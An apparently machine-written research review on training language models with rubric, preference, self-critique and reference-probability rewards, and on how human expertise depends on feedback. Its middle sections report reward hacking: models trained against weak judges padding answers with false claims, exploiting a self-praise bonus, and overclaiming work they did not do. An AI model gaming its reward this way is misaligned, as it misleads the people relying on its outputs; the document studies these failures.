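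Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training causes more factual errors. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2026, reports growing evidence that reasoning models make more of them. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues searched 58 sources for a study in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same. They found none. In one comparison of 12 pairs of systems, all four that had combined imitation with reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions, while all three that had used reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them. But the data and rewards also differed, so the training method may not be the cause. Yu and colleagues stress that the lack of proof doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

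*MedAgent-R1* (2026) shows how such harm could go unnoticed. Its agents look up medical evidence before they answer. Rewarding only the final answer raised ratings for correctness by 0.60 but lowered ratings for factual support by 0.43, because the model retrieved evidence and then didn't use it. The overall rating still rose. A reward that also covered use of the evidence restored factual support with almost no loss of correctness, so the training doesn't have to cause this harm.

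The evidence on instruction following is less clear, because the two Qwen experiments on the same maths data gave conflicting results. The order of training also matters. After training a model on chat, Yin and colleagues trained it further on maths, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

Training on checkable problems also makes models' output more uniform. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) measured a steady decline in the variety of models' wording, logic and meaning as training went on. This loss matters more when a user asks for ten different research ideas than when they ask for the solution to a maths problem, where one good method is enough.

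### Will scale and variety bring broad transfer?

Some researchers expect these limits to fade as companies train models for longer and in more varied environments. Yue and colleagues, despite their sceptical results, call for larger-scale training and for environments in which a model acts many times. A model that answers a maths problem in one reply gets no practice at recovering from a failed command or working with a vague request. Training in thousands of different environments might provide that practice, and skills that help in all of them may be general. There is some small-scale support for this. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the maths set, Qwen's planning score rose from 66% to 72% and its BoxNet score with 1,024 attempts rose from 51% to 67%, but its score for following instructions fell by another 3 points.

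The opposing view is that judgment transfers poorly. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that a model's taste comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training to predict text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. He estimates that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall, which would explain why taste has lagged. Taste could still improve under this argument, and he thought pretraining might speed up in 2026.

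Yin and colleagues' results favour the second view, since chat performance stopped improving even with 46 times as many checkable questions. But all those questions called for a single short answer, so the larger set covered more subjects without adding new kinds of activity. The optimists' claim is about environments that no published experiment of this sort has included. Longer training by itself looks less promising. When Cheng and colleagues nearly doubled the computation, average scores for the model trained on maths and code levelled off, and its progress was harder to predict outside mathematics than within it.

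### Why released models can't settle it

Even if the leading models that are best at mathematics also write the best memos, maths training may not be the reason. Each company chooses its own pretraining text, model size, training environments and human feedback, and changes many of these at once with every release. A new model that is better at both mathematics and memos may have had more maths training, better pretraining or direct training on memos.

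A difference between two models is just as ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, beat GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's office work despite similar benchmark results. This could mean that skill at checkable tasks transfers poorly and Anthropic trained Fable on more office work, or equally that Anthropic's checkable environments were more varied and taught more general skills.

Open models have the same problem, even though researchers know more about how they were made. Bhaskar and colleagues found that several well-known models trained for mathematics did worse at chat and creative writing than the team's own models, by 10 to 25 points on average. Some of the maths models had learned by imitating another model's solutions, the method that did the most damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The gap could therefore come from the maths problems, the imitation or the lack of any chat training.

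## Can models be trained directly on work with no checkable answer?

Developers already train models on work that no program can grade, using scores from a language model that acts as a judge. This training improves answers to open-ended questions in medicine and science, at least for a while. If it continues for long with a weak judge, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, and even an accurate judge rewards only what its instructions describe.

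The training cycle is the same as with verifiable rewards, but the score for each response comes from a rubric, comparisons between responses, the model's own critique, or the probability the model assigns to a known answer.

### Rubric scores

A rubric replaces one hard question, whether a response is good, with several easier ones. A model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

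*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the answer key, this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. For a question about severe acidosis, the criteria included using the right formula, recommending a specific dose for the first four hours and explaining why the first dose should be only partial. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

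In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one mark, instead of adding up the criteria by formula. The model trained this way was compared with one trained on a single overall mark from 1 to 10. Its relative gains were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

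A smaller experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

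The rubric and the reference answer helped about equally, and using both helped most. In the main experiments, rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so part of the gain there may reflect that judge's preferences. Those preferences are less likely to explain the gain on multiple-choice questions.

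### How a worse report can win

Suppose a company trains a model to write reports on whether to redesign its invoicing system. Report A traces 34 of 40 past faults to the date-handling module and recommends repairing it. Report B recommends a complete redesign for general reasons. A padded version of Report B adds an invented fault count and guessed costs.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report B, padded |
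|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States the number and causes of past faults | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compares the costs of redesign and repair | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discusses the risks of switching systems | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opens with a summary | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **20** | **0.80** | **0.55** | **1.00** |

Report A advises against switching, but it loses points for leaving out the risks of switching. If these three reports formed a training group, their advantages would be +0.09, −1.27 and +1.18. The program would reinforce the padded report 13 times as strongly as the good one.

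The judge made no mistake here, because the padded report does state a number and compare costs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, separates errors by the judge from errors in the specification and points out that a better judge fixes only the first kind. The company could add a criterion that the fault count must match the records, but it couldn't add one that the recommendation must be right unless somebody already knew the right recommendation.

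### Preferences and self-critique

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a mark. A reward model can learn from such choices by giving each response a score *s*, so that:

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B)

Here σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

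*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes training that combines several rewards. Rule-based programs check code, logic and instruction following. For tasks without a verifier, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and a penalty discourages excessive length. For research reports, a model judge marks each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

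A model can also act as its own judge. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model that writes several responses and then compares them in pairs, guided by rubrics. The report doesn't spell out how the comparisons become a reward, but a simple method would be the share that each response wins:

*r*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / (*K* − 1)

Here *K* is the number of responses and *v*ᵢ is the number of other responses that response *i* beats. Moonshot used this kind of feedback for creative writing and open-ended questions. Kimi's announcement also describes research reports as work without a verifiable reward. To keep the critic accurate, Moonshot kept updating it on problems with verifiable answers during training.

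Two of the rubrics block known tricks by forbidding responses to open with a compliment to the user or explain why they are good. *Kimi K2* also acknowledges that the model may overstate its certainty on unsettled questions, because the rules discourage hedging and reward a single decisive answer. In July 2025 the model ranked fifth overall in a public vote where people compared responses without knowing which model wrote them. That ranking reflects all of its training, so it doesn't show how much self-critique contributed.

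*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) isolates the effect better. A small model wrote a rubric for each part of a text-based crafting task and scored its own work. It succeeded on 72.3% of tasks, compared with 73.1% when the much larger Kimi model wrote and applied the rubrics. Training the small model to write rubrics that matched verified outcomes raised its success rate to 74.8%. That gain depended on verified outcomes, which a redesign memo doesn't have.

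### The probability of a known answer

Many questions outside mathematics have a known answer that a program can't easily recognise, because a correct response may word it differently. A reference-probability reward avoids the comparison. The model writes its reasoning, the training program puts the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer:

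*R* = *P*(*y** | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *z* is the model's reasoning and *y** is the reference answer. Suppose a line of reasoning leads to the correct answer 30% of the time. A verifier would give it a reward of 1 in three samples out of ten and 0 in the rest, while this method gives 0.3 every time. If only one wording counts as correct, both methods give the same average reward, but this one's signal is less noisy.

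Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced this version as VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. VeriFree raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate verifier model reached 65.9%.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces, so one unexpected word can ruin the reward. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They therefore use the average and subtract what the model would have scored without any reasoning:

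*R* = max(0, *m* − *m*₀)

Here *m* is the average token probability with the reasoning and *m*₀ is the average without it. Subtracting *m*₀ keeps the model from earning a reward just because an answer was easy to guess. Across seven benchmarks, this method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.9% to 53.6%. A model trained with a separate verifier scored 52.0%, and VeriFree scored 49.4% when Yu and colleagues reproduced it.

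According to *Checking the Checkers*, the averaged reward agreed well with human labels on general questions, with an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a verifier model and 0.61 for fixed rules. The averaged reward still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases. *DARL* (2026) builds on this kind of reward and tries to encourage more varied answers.

These methods suit short answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Two good memos on the invoicing system might not share a single sentence, so the probability a model assigns to a reference memo would depend heavily on the memo's wording.

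### Grading software patches without running them

Some software tasks have no usable tests, even though developers have plenty of test results from similar tasks. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used such results to train a grader that reads the full record of a coding agent's work and predicts whether the patch is correct. It runs no code. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

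*s* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

When the grader chose the best of 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, Qwen3-Coder-Max's resolve rate rose from 67.0% to 74.6%, and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash's rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. The grader needed a lot of training data. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse patches as the number of candidates grew, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to get a high score.

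A grader that helps choose better patches can still fail as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early graders that improved patch selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

Suppose an agent writes four patches, two of them correct. A grader gives the correct patches 0.95 and 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.60 and 0.55. The top-scoring patch is correct, so the other three scores don't matter to someone who only wants the best patch. Training, however, uses all four scores. The correct patches get advantages of +1.51 and −1.29, and the wrong ones get 0 and −0.22, so training would discourage the second correct patch far more than either wrong one.

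The grader that failed in training had an AUROC 0.095 lower than the other grader's and about three times the calibration error. The comparison doesn't show which weakness caused the failure. Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so poor ranking is probably at least part of the cause.

The final grader worked best when combined with tests. The combined reward was 1 + *s* for a patch that passed, *s* for one that failed and *s* − 0.5 for unfinished work. A passing patch therefore never scored below a failing one, and the grader mainly ranked patches with the same test result. An agent trained this way resolved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. Training on the grader alone gave faster progress early on but weaker results later.

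### What happens when training continues

Two 2026 studies trained models against one judge and checked the results with stronger ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same model on the hardest HealthBench questions every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Generous grading alone could explain GPT-4o-mini's higher scores, but not the decline in Claude's. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

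In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the credit a model received for criteria it had newly learned to satisfy. In medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit early on and 65% later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated claims as stated, or gave credit for being on the right topic.

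The better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the problem with the rubric itself. When the panel used the rubric to compare the medical model trained with this judge to the original model, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

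Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, and the responses did become longer and contain more false claims. The evidence is a correlation. The panel also consists of models, although they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with one another.

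Judges can also reward style. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge one of four biases, such as a bonus for self-praise. The small model they trained learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8% to 36.1%, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4%.

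The model learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. In instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a preference for certain words at about step 116, but the self-praise bonus only at about step 478. Wang and colleagues link this difference to how often each feature already appeared in good answers. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, so the ordinary part of the reward initially discouraged it.

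A second model judge may not expose the problem. On a strict test of instruction following, the self-praising model scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for the model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares chat responses, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

### Remedies

A better judge reduces exploitation but costs more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every response. Their cheaper alternative, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Removing half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science, compared with training without dropout. For smaller models, the gains ranged from nothing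 to about 5 points.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The ordinary science run had reached 67.5% at its peak, so stopping there would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. The training judge's score keeps rising, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the model absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

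*Reward Engine* (2026) tries to find faults in a reward before training begins. It tests the reward on counterexamples, checks every repair against earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. Freezing keeps the standard from drifting, but Yang and colleagues blame fixed rubrics for making shortcuts easy to learn, so the counterexamples have to cover most of those shortcuts in advance.

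Including some tasks with checkable answers in the training also helps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

### Which work becomes partly checkable

These methods work best where people already know what a good result contains. Reference probabilities make it possible to train on factual and scientific questions whose answers vary in wording. Rubrics do the same for medical advice, explanations and the parts of a research report that an expert can list in advance. A learned grader like SWE-RM learns from test results to score similar patches that have no tests, but it has the same gaps as the tests behind its training data. For example, it isn't trained to reward clear documentation if those tests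 didn't check for it.

For the invoicing memo, a rubric could reward an accurate fault count, costs that add up and a fair account of the alternatives. If the judge can open the fault records, it can check the memo against them. If it sees only the memo, it rewards claims of having done the work, and Greenblatt blames this kind of grading for overclaims.

Rubrics are much worse at catching faults that nobody thought to list, such as a misleading emphasis or an impressive but irrelevant analysis. None of the four rewards supplies the missing knowledge when experts disagree or the outcome is years away. A preference model would learn which recommendation readers like, and a self-critic would apply the same judgment that produced the memo. Model judges agree only weakly with researchers about which proposals are promising, so training a model on their scores could make its proposals more appealing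 to the judges without making them more worth pursuing.

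## How do human experts fare where feedback is poor, and does the comparison hold for agents?

Experienced people judge well when their work follows regular patterns and they soon find out whether they were right. Without those conditions, experience often makes people more confident but not more accurate. The comparison helps explain why agents can be confident and wrong, but agents learn differently from people, and the psychologists who identified these conditions were writing about people.

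### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for expert intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman had long studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied the skill of professionals such as firefighters, and they had expected to disagree.

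Some researchers treat intuition as a form of recognition. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviewers questioned them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings.

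A stock trader has no such cues to learn, because if public information showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Practice can't make up for missing cues, but people can learn from uncertain ones. Poker players, for example, can learn which bets are favourable even though good bets often lose.

Confidence is a poor guide to skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Accurate feedback therefore doesn't always correct confidence, at least when it comes as a statistic about many cases.

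### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "kind" if it gives people plentiful, accurate feedback on their judgments and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *Is teaching a wicked game?* quotes his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows how weather systems develop and soon learns whether each forecast was accurate.

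As an example of a wicked environment, *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century physician in New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared, by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because his unwashed hands spread the disease, and every new case strengthened his belief in his method.

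Hogarth and colleagues explain such errors by comparing the situation in which people learn with the one in which they apply what they have learned. The two may differ because some cases are missing from experience, because conditions have changed, or because people's own actions affected the outcomes. More experience helps if the differences are random, but it may not if they are systematic, as with the physician, who could have seen a thousand more patients without discovering his mistake.

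### How a selector stays confident

People also learn the wrong lesson when they see outcomes only for the cases they accept. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe their 1978 formal model of this problem. An employer who rejects an applicant can't observe how that person would have done the job. The success rate among the people hired depends on the employer's judgment, but also on how many applicants were suitable, what share the employer hired, and how the employer treated those hired afterwards. In many combinations of these conditions, people with poor judgment get enough good results to become and remain overconfident.

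Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 70 of them would do it well, and a selector hires 20. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* gives a formula for the share of all applicants who get the job and succeed:

*P*(hired and successful) = *b* × *s* + *r* × √(*b*(1 − *b*) × *s*(1 − *s*))

Here *b* is the share of applicants who would do well (0.7), *s* is the share the selector hires (0.2), and *r* is the correlation between the selector's decisions and how the applicants would perform. If the selector has no ability, *r* is 0 and the result is 0.14, so 14 of the 20 hires succeed, the same as random selection would achieve on average. Even a selector slightly worse than chance (*r* = −0.1) gets about 12 successes.

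Now suppose the company assigns mentors to its new staff, and they rescue half of the hires who would otherwise have failed.

| Selector | Hires who succeed | Rejected applicants who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No ability | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 |
| No ability, with mentors | 17 of 20 | 68 of 80, if they also had mentors |
| Some ability (*r* = 0.16), no mentors | 17 of 20 | 53 of 80 |

The selector sees only how the hires turn out, and 17 successes could come from either judgment or mentoring. The selector may also count the rejections as successes, since *Why don't they learn?* suggests that hiring managers probably assume their rejections were correct. A selector with no ability and no mentors would then count 94 right decisions out of 100. The true number is 38, the 14 good hires plus the 24 rejected applicants who would have failed.

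The company could test the selector by also hiring 20 of the rejected applicants at random. If the selector had no ability and the hires had mentors, about 17 of the 20 would succeed, the same as among the selector's own choices. With the more able selector and no mentors, about 13 would. But with groups of only 20, a difference between 17 and 13 could easily be chance, and hiring people one expects to fail is expensive. Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same dilemma for a waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well. To find out whether he can spot generous customers, he would have to serve some of them badly and risk losing their tips.

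Investors can distort their own feedback by choosing when to sell. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) propose that investors judge their ability by the gains and losses they have realised, ignoring the losing shares they still hold. Among customers of a Dutch bank and in experiments, people who more often sold at a gain were overconfident in their investment ability. In the experiments, this also led them to take more risk.

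### Which professions develop expertise

Research on many professions broadly fits the two conditions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that experts' performance depends on the kind of task. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise in professions including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group more often had predictable outcomes, practice, good feedback, and materials that stay the same while the expert examines them.

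The professions differ in many other ways, and so did the research on them. Shanteau notes that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, while cognitive psychologists had studied fields such as physics. Comparisons within a profession avoid some of these problems. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they do well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule.

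Weather forecasters show the same pattern. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, 1997) found that forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and largely agreed with one another. They did better than a forecasting model then in use and about as well as a linear model. They are less successful at predicting hail. Physicians are also expert in some diagnoses and not others, but their feedback is often worse. Hogarth compares the meteorologist with an emergency-room physician, who also has a lot of relevant knowledge but must decide quickly and works in a wicked environment.

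### The dispute over psychotherapists

Psychotherapists work closely with clients for months but rarely learn how those clients are doing a year later. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, reviewed research on therapists' decisions and results and concluded that the profession had not demonstrated expertise, by which they meant that therapists did not improve with experience.

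The best evidence comes from studies that follow the same therapists over time. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) used records of 6,591 patients and 170 therapists, with an average of 4.7 years of data per therapist. The therapists' results gradually got worse. A 2022 replication by Germer and colleagues largely found no link between experience and outcomes. Experienced therapists often take on harder cases, which may hide some improvement.

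The 2014 article drew several objections, which Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy*, answered:

- Hendlin found the claim insulting and mistaken. Tracey and colleagues replied that some individual therapists may well be experts, since their claim was about the profession.
- Oddli and colleagues pointed to evidence that experienced therapists think differently from beginners. Tracey and colleagues answered that nobody had tied this difference to better results for clients.
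- McMahan said the article had ignored supervision. Tracey and colleagues agreed that supervision can provide feedback, but noted that therapists get most of it during training.
- Shanteau and Weiss suggested defining expertise as agreement with a profession's accepted theory and practice, a standard that therapists would probably meet.

The last objection matters most for hard-to-check work in general. An astrologer can also be an expert by that standard, a problem Shanteau and Weiss acknowledged. Tracey and colleagues insist on judging therapists by their clients' outcomes. Researchers face the same choice when they grade a model by its agreement with experts, as in the TASTE study of research proposals.

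Better feedback seems to help somewhat. Programmes that show therapists how each client is progressing are associated with better results for those clients. Tracey and colleagues say nobody has shown that this feedback makes therapists better over time, though other longitudinal research suggests that therapists can improve where feedback is more systematic. Tracey and colleagues consider feedback necessary but insufficient, and think therapists also need to set aside time to test their beliefs about what works and look for evidence against them.

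### Political forecasts

Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political and economic forecasting found even less benefit from expertise. After 15 years, he found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein conclude from this that the task is impossible, because large historical events are too complex to predict so far ahead. But long-term forecasters also get very little feedback. Someone who waits ten years for each result has few chances to learn, even if there are patterns to find. Either problem could explain why experts do as badly as beginners, but more feedback can help only if the outcome is at least partly predictable.

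### What improves judgment when outcomes are slow or missing

One remedy is to have people state forecasts as probabilities and score those forecasts against the results. This training can improve calibration, but Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) noted that people whose calibration had improved did no better on questions with different content. They suggested that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they already prefer, and that writing down as much evidence as possible before answering should reduce this bias.

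Another approach is to create a kind environment artificially. In research that Hogarth and colleagues describe, people watched a simulation produce one outcome after another, and then gave quite accurate probability estimates on problems that people usually get wrong. The simulation must behave like the real situation, so it is hard to build when nobody knows how that situation behaves.

Structured procedures make judgments more consistent. In a structured interview, for example, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers the same way. HumRRO, a research organisation, reports that the psychologist Paul Sackett reanalysed decades of hiring research and found that structured interviews may be the best predictor of job performance, ahead of tests of cognitive ability.

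Criticism from colleagues can expose weaknesses in a plan before any outcome does. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster. Each member spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then the team shares them, starting with the leader. The method makes it easier to voice doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan. Kahneman and Klein both recommend it and explain their reasoning, but they give no measurements of its effect. A premortem could also make a team equally pessimistic about good and bad plans, as happened with GPT-5.2-Codex when Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs in patches.

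The evidence is strongest for simple statistical rules. Kahneman and Klein cite Grove and colleagues' review of 136 studies that compared such rules with human judgment, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

The rules can be simple. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes describes a study of 111 graduate students. An equally weighted sum of each student's undergraduate grades, test scores and a measure of their college's selectivity explained 23% of the variation in later faculty ratings, while the admissions committee's own ratings explained 4%. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the committee because it excludes rejected applicants, who may include those the committee judged most accurately.

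Much of a rule's advantage over human judgment comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's past judgments, then gave the clinician and the model new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rule every time.

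Employers still resist such rules. Highhouse, in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, attributes this to a belief that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly, which makes a rule with known errors look inadequate. Neumann (2021) found that a brief lesson persuaded more people to use a decision rule and made their predictions more accurate, but only temporarily.

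Rules also need data that many hard-to-check tasks lack. Kahneman and Klein list a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases among the requirements. A bank has both for personal loans, but a company deciding whether to redesign its invoicing system has neither, so structure and criticism are more realistic options for it.

### Where the comparison with agents fits

Applying these findings to agents is an inference. Hogarth and colleagues come close to discussing agents when they mention that machine-learning experts test whether results from one sample hold in another. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), an informal blog post, calls computer science a kind environment because compilers and interpreters highlight errors at once, but it is about how people learn. Wei and Karpathy write about AI, and their conditions for training models on a task closely resemble the conditions under which people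 develop skill.

The comparison fits best when training rewards are misleading. If a model judge gives high marks to padded reports, the model being trained learns to pad, much as the physician trusted his method more with each new typhoid case. A similar problem can arise during a job when an agent checks its work with a test based on its own misreading of the task.

Agents' uneven abilities also resemble fractionated expertise. The same model can repair code well but judge research proposals with close to chance accuracy, just as an auditor can be good with accounts but poor at spotting fraud. A user who has seen an agent program well may trust its strategic advice too much, just as clients trust a financial analyst's share tips because the analyst understands the company. The analyst may understand the company and still be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

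Overconfidence in coding is harder to explain this way, because coding agents greatly overestimate their success even though tests give models unusually good feedback on code. This is probably because the tests grade only the code, not the agent's stated confidence, while a meteorologist gets feedback on the forecast itself. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, models became much better calibrated when the reward also depended on confidence, which supports this explanation. A kind environment for one skill may therefore do little for another, even when a person or model uses both on the same task.

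Selective feedback applies more to the companies that use agents than to the agents' training. A model trained with a verifier gets a verdict on every attempt, including the bad ones, as if the selector had hired all 100 applicants. A company that adopts only the patches its reviewing agent approves never learns how many of the rejected ones would have worked, though it could estimate this by having a person check a random sample of them.

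### Where the comparison breaks down

People carry the lessons of one case into the next, whether the lessons are right or wrong. Many deployed models don't, because their parameters stay fixed between jobs. Such a model can't grow overconfident through years of flattering results or learn from a disaster. Its confidence comes from its training and its current input. The comparison with people is more relevant if the agent keeps notes or the developer trains later models on records of its work. Notes can preserve mistakes, as they did in the experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues.

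Models can also practise far more than any person. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours to acquire their skill. In Cheng and colleagues' training runs, a model wrote about 1.6 million answers to mathematics problems, which would take a person about 267,000 hours at ten minutes per answer. A model can therefore easily get enough practice on tasks with a reliable verifier.

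On other tasks, the benefit of scale depends on what is wrong with the feedback. If the feedback is noisy but accurate on average, a model might learn weak patterns that no single person would see enough cases to notice. Statistical rules also have this advantage. If the feedback is systematically wrong, more practice can make the model worse, as happened in long training with a weak judge.

A model also learns from a great deal of human experience recorded in its training text. A manager may see the results of only two or three system redesigns in a career, while a model may have been trained on accounts of thousands. The model doesn't have to wait years for those outcomes, so slow feedback may limit it less than it limits a person.

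But written experience has its own gaps. Hogarth and colleagues note that journalists trying to explain business success tend to study successful businesses and leave out failed ones. Accounts of system redesigns may be skewed in the same way, and many were probably written before the long-term drawbacks were known. Text also contains confident opinions from stockbrokers and political forecasters as well as from chess masters. A model trained to predict text learns what experts in each field tend to say, whether or not those experts had good feedback.

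Developers can run some experiments on agents that would be impractical with people. They can give copies of one agent the same task with different feedback or, if the budget allows, have agents carry out two competing research proposals. Carrying out both would show the result of the proposal that would otherwise have been rejected, whereas the hiring manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. Developers can't do this for one-off decisions such as the invoicing redesign.
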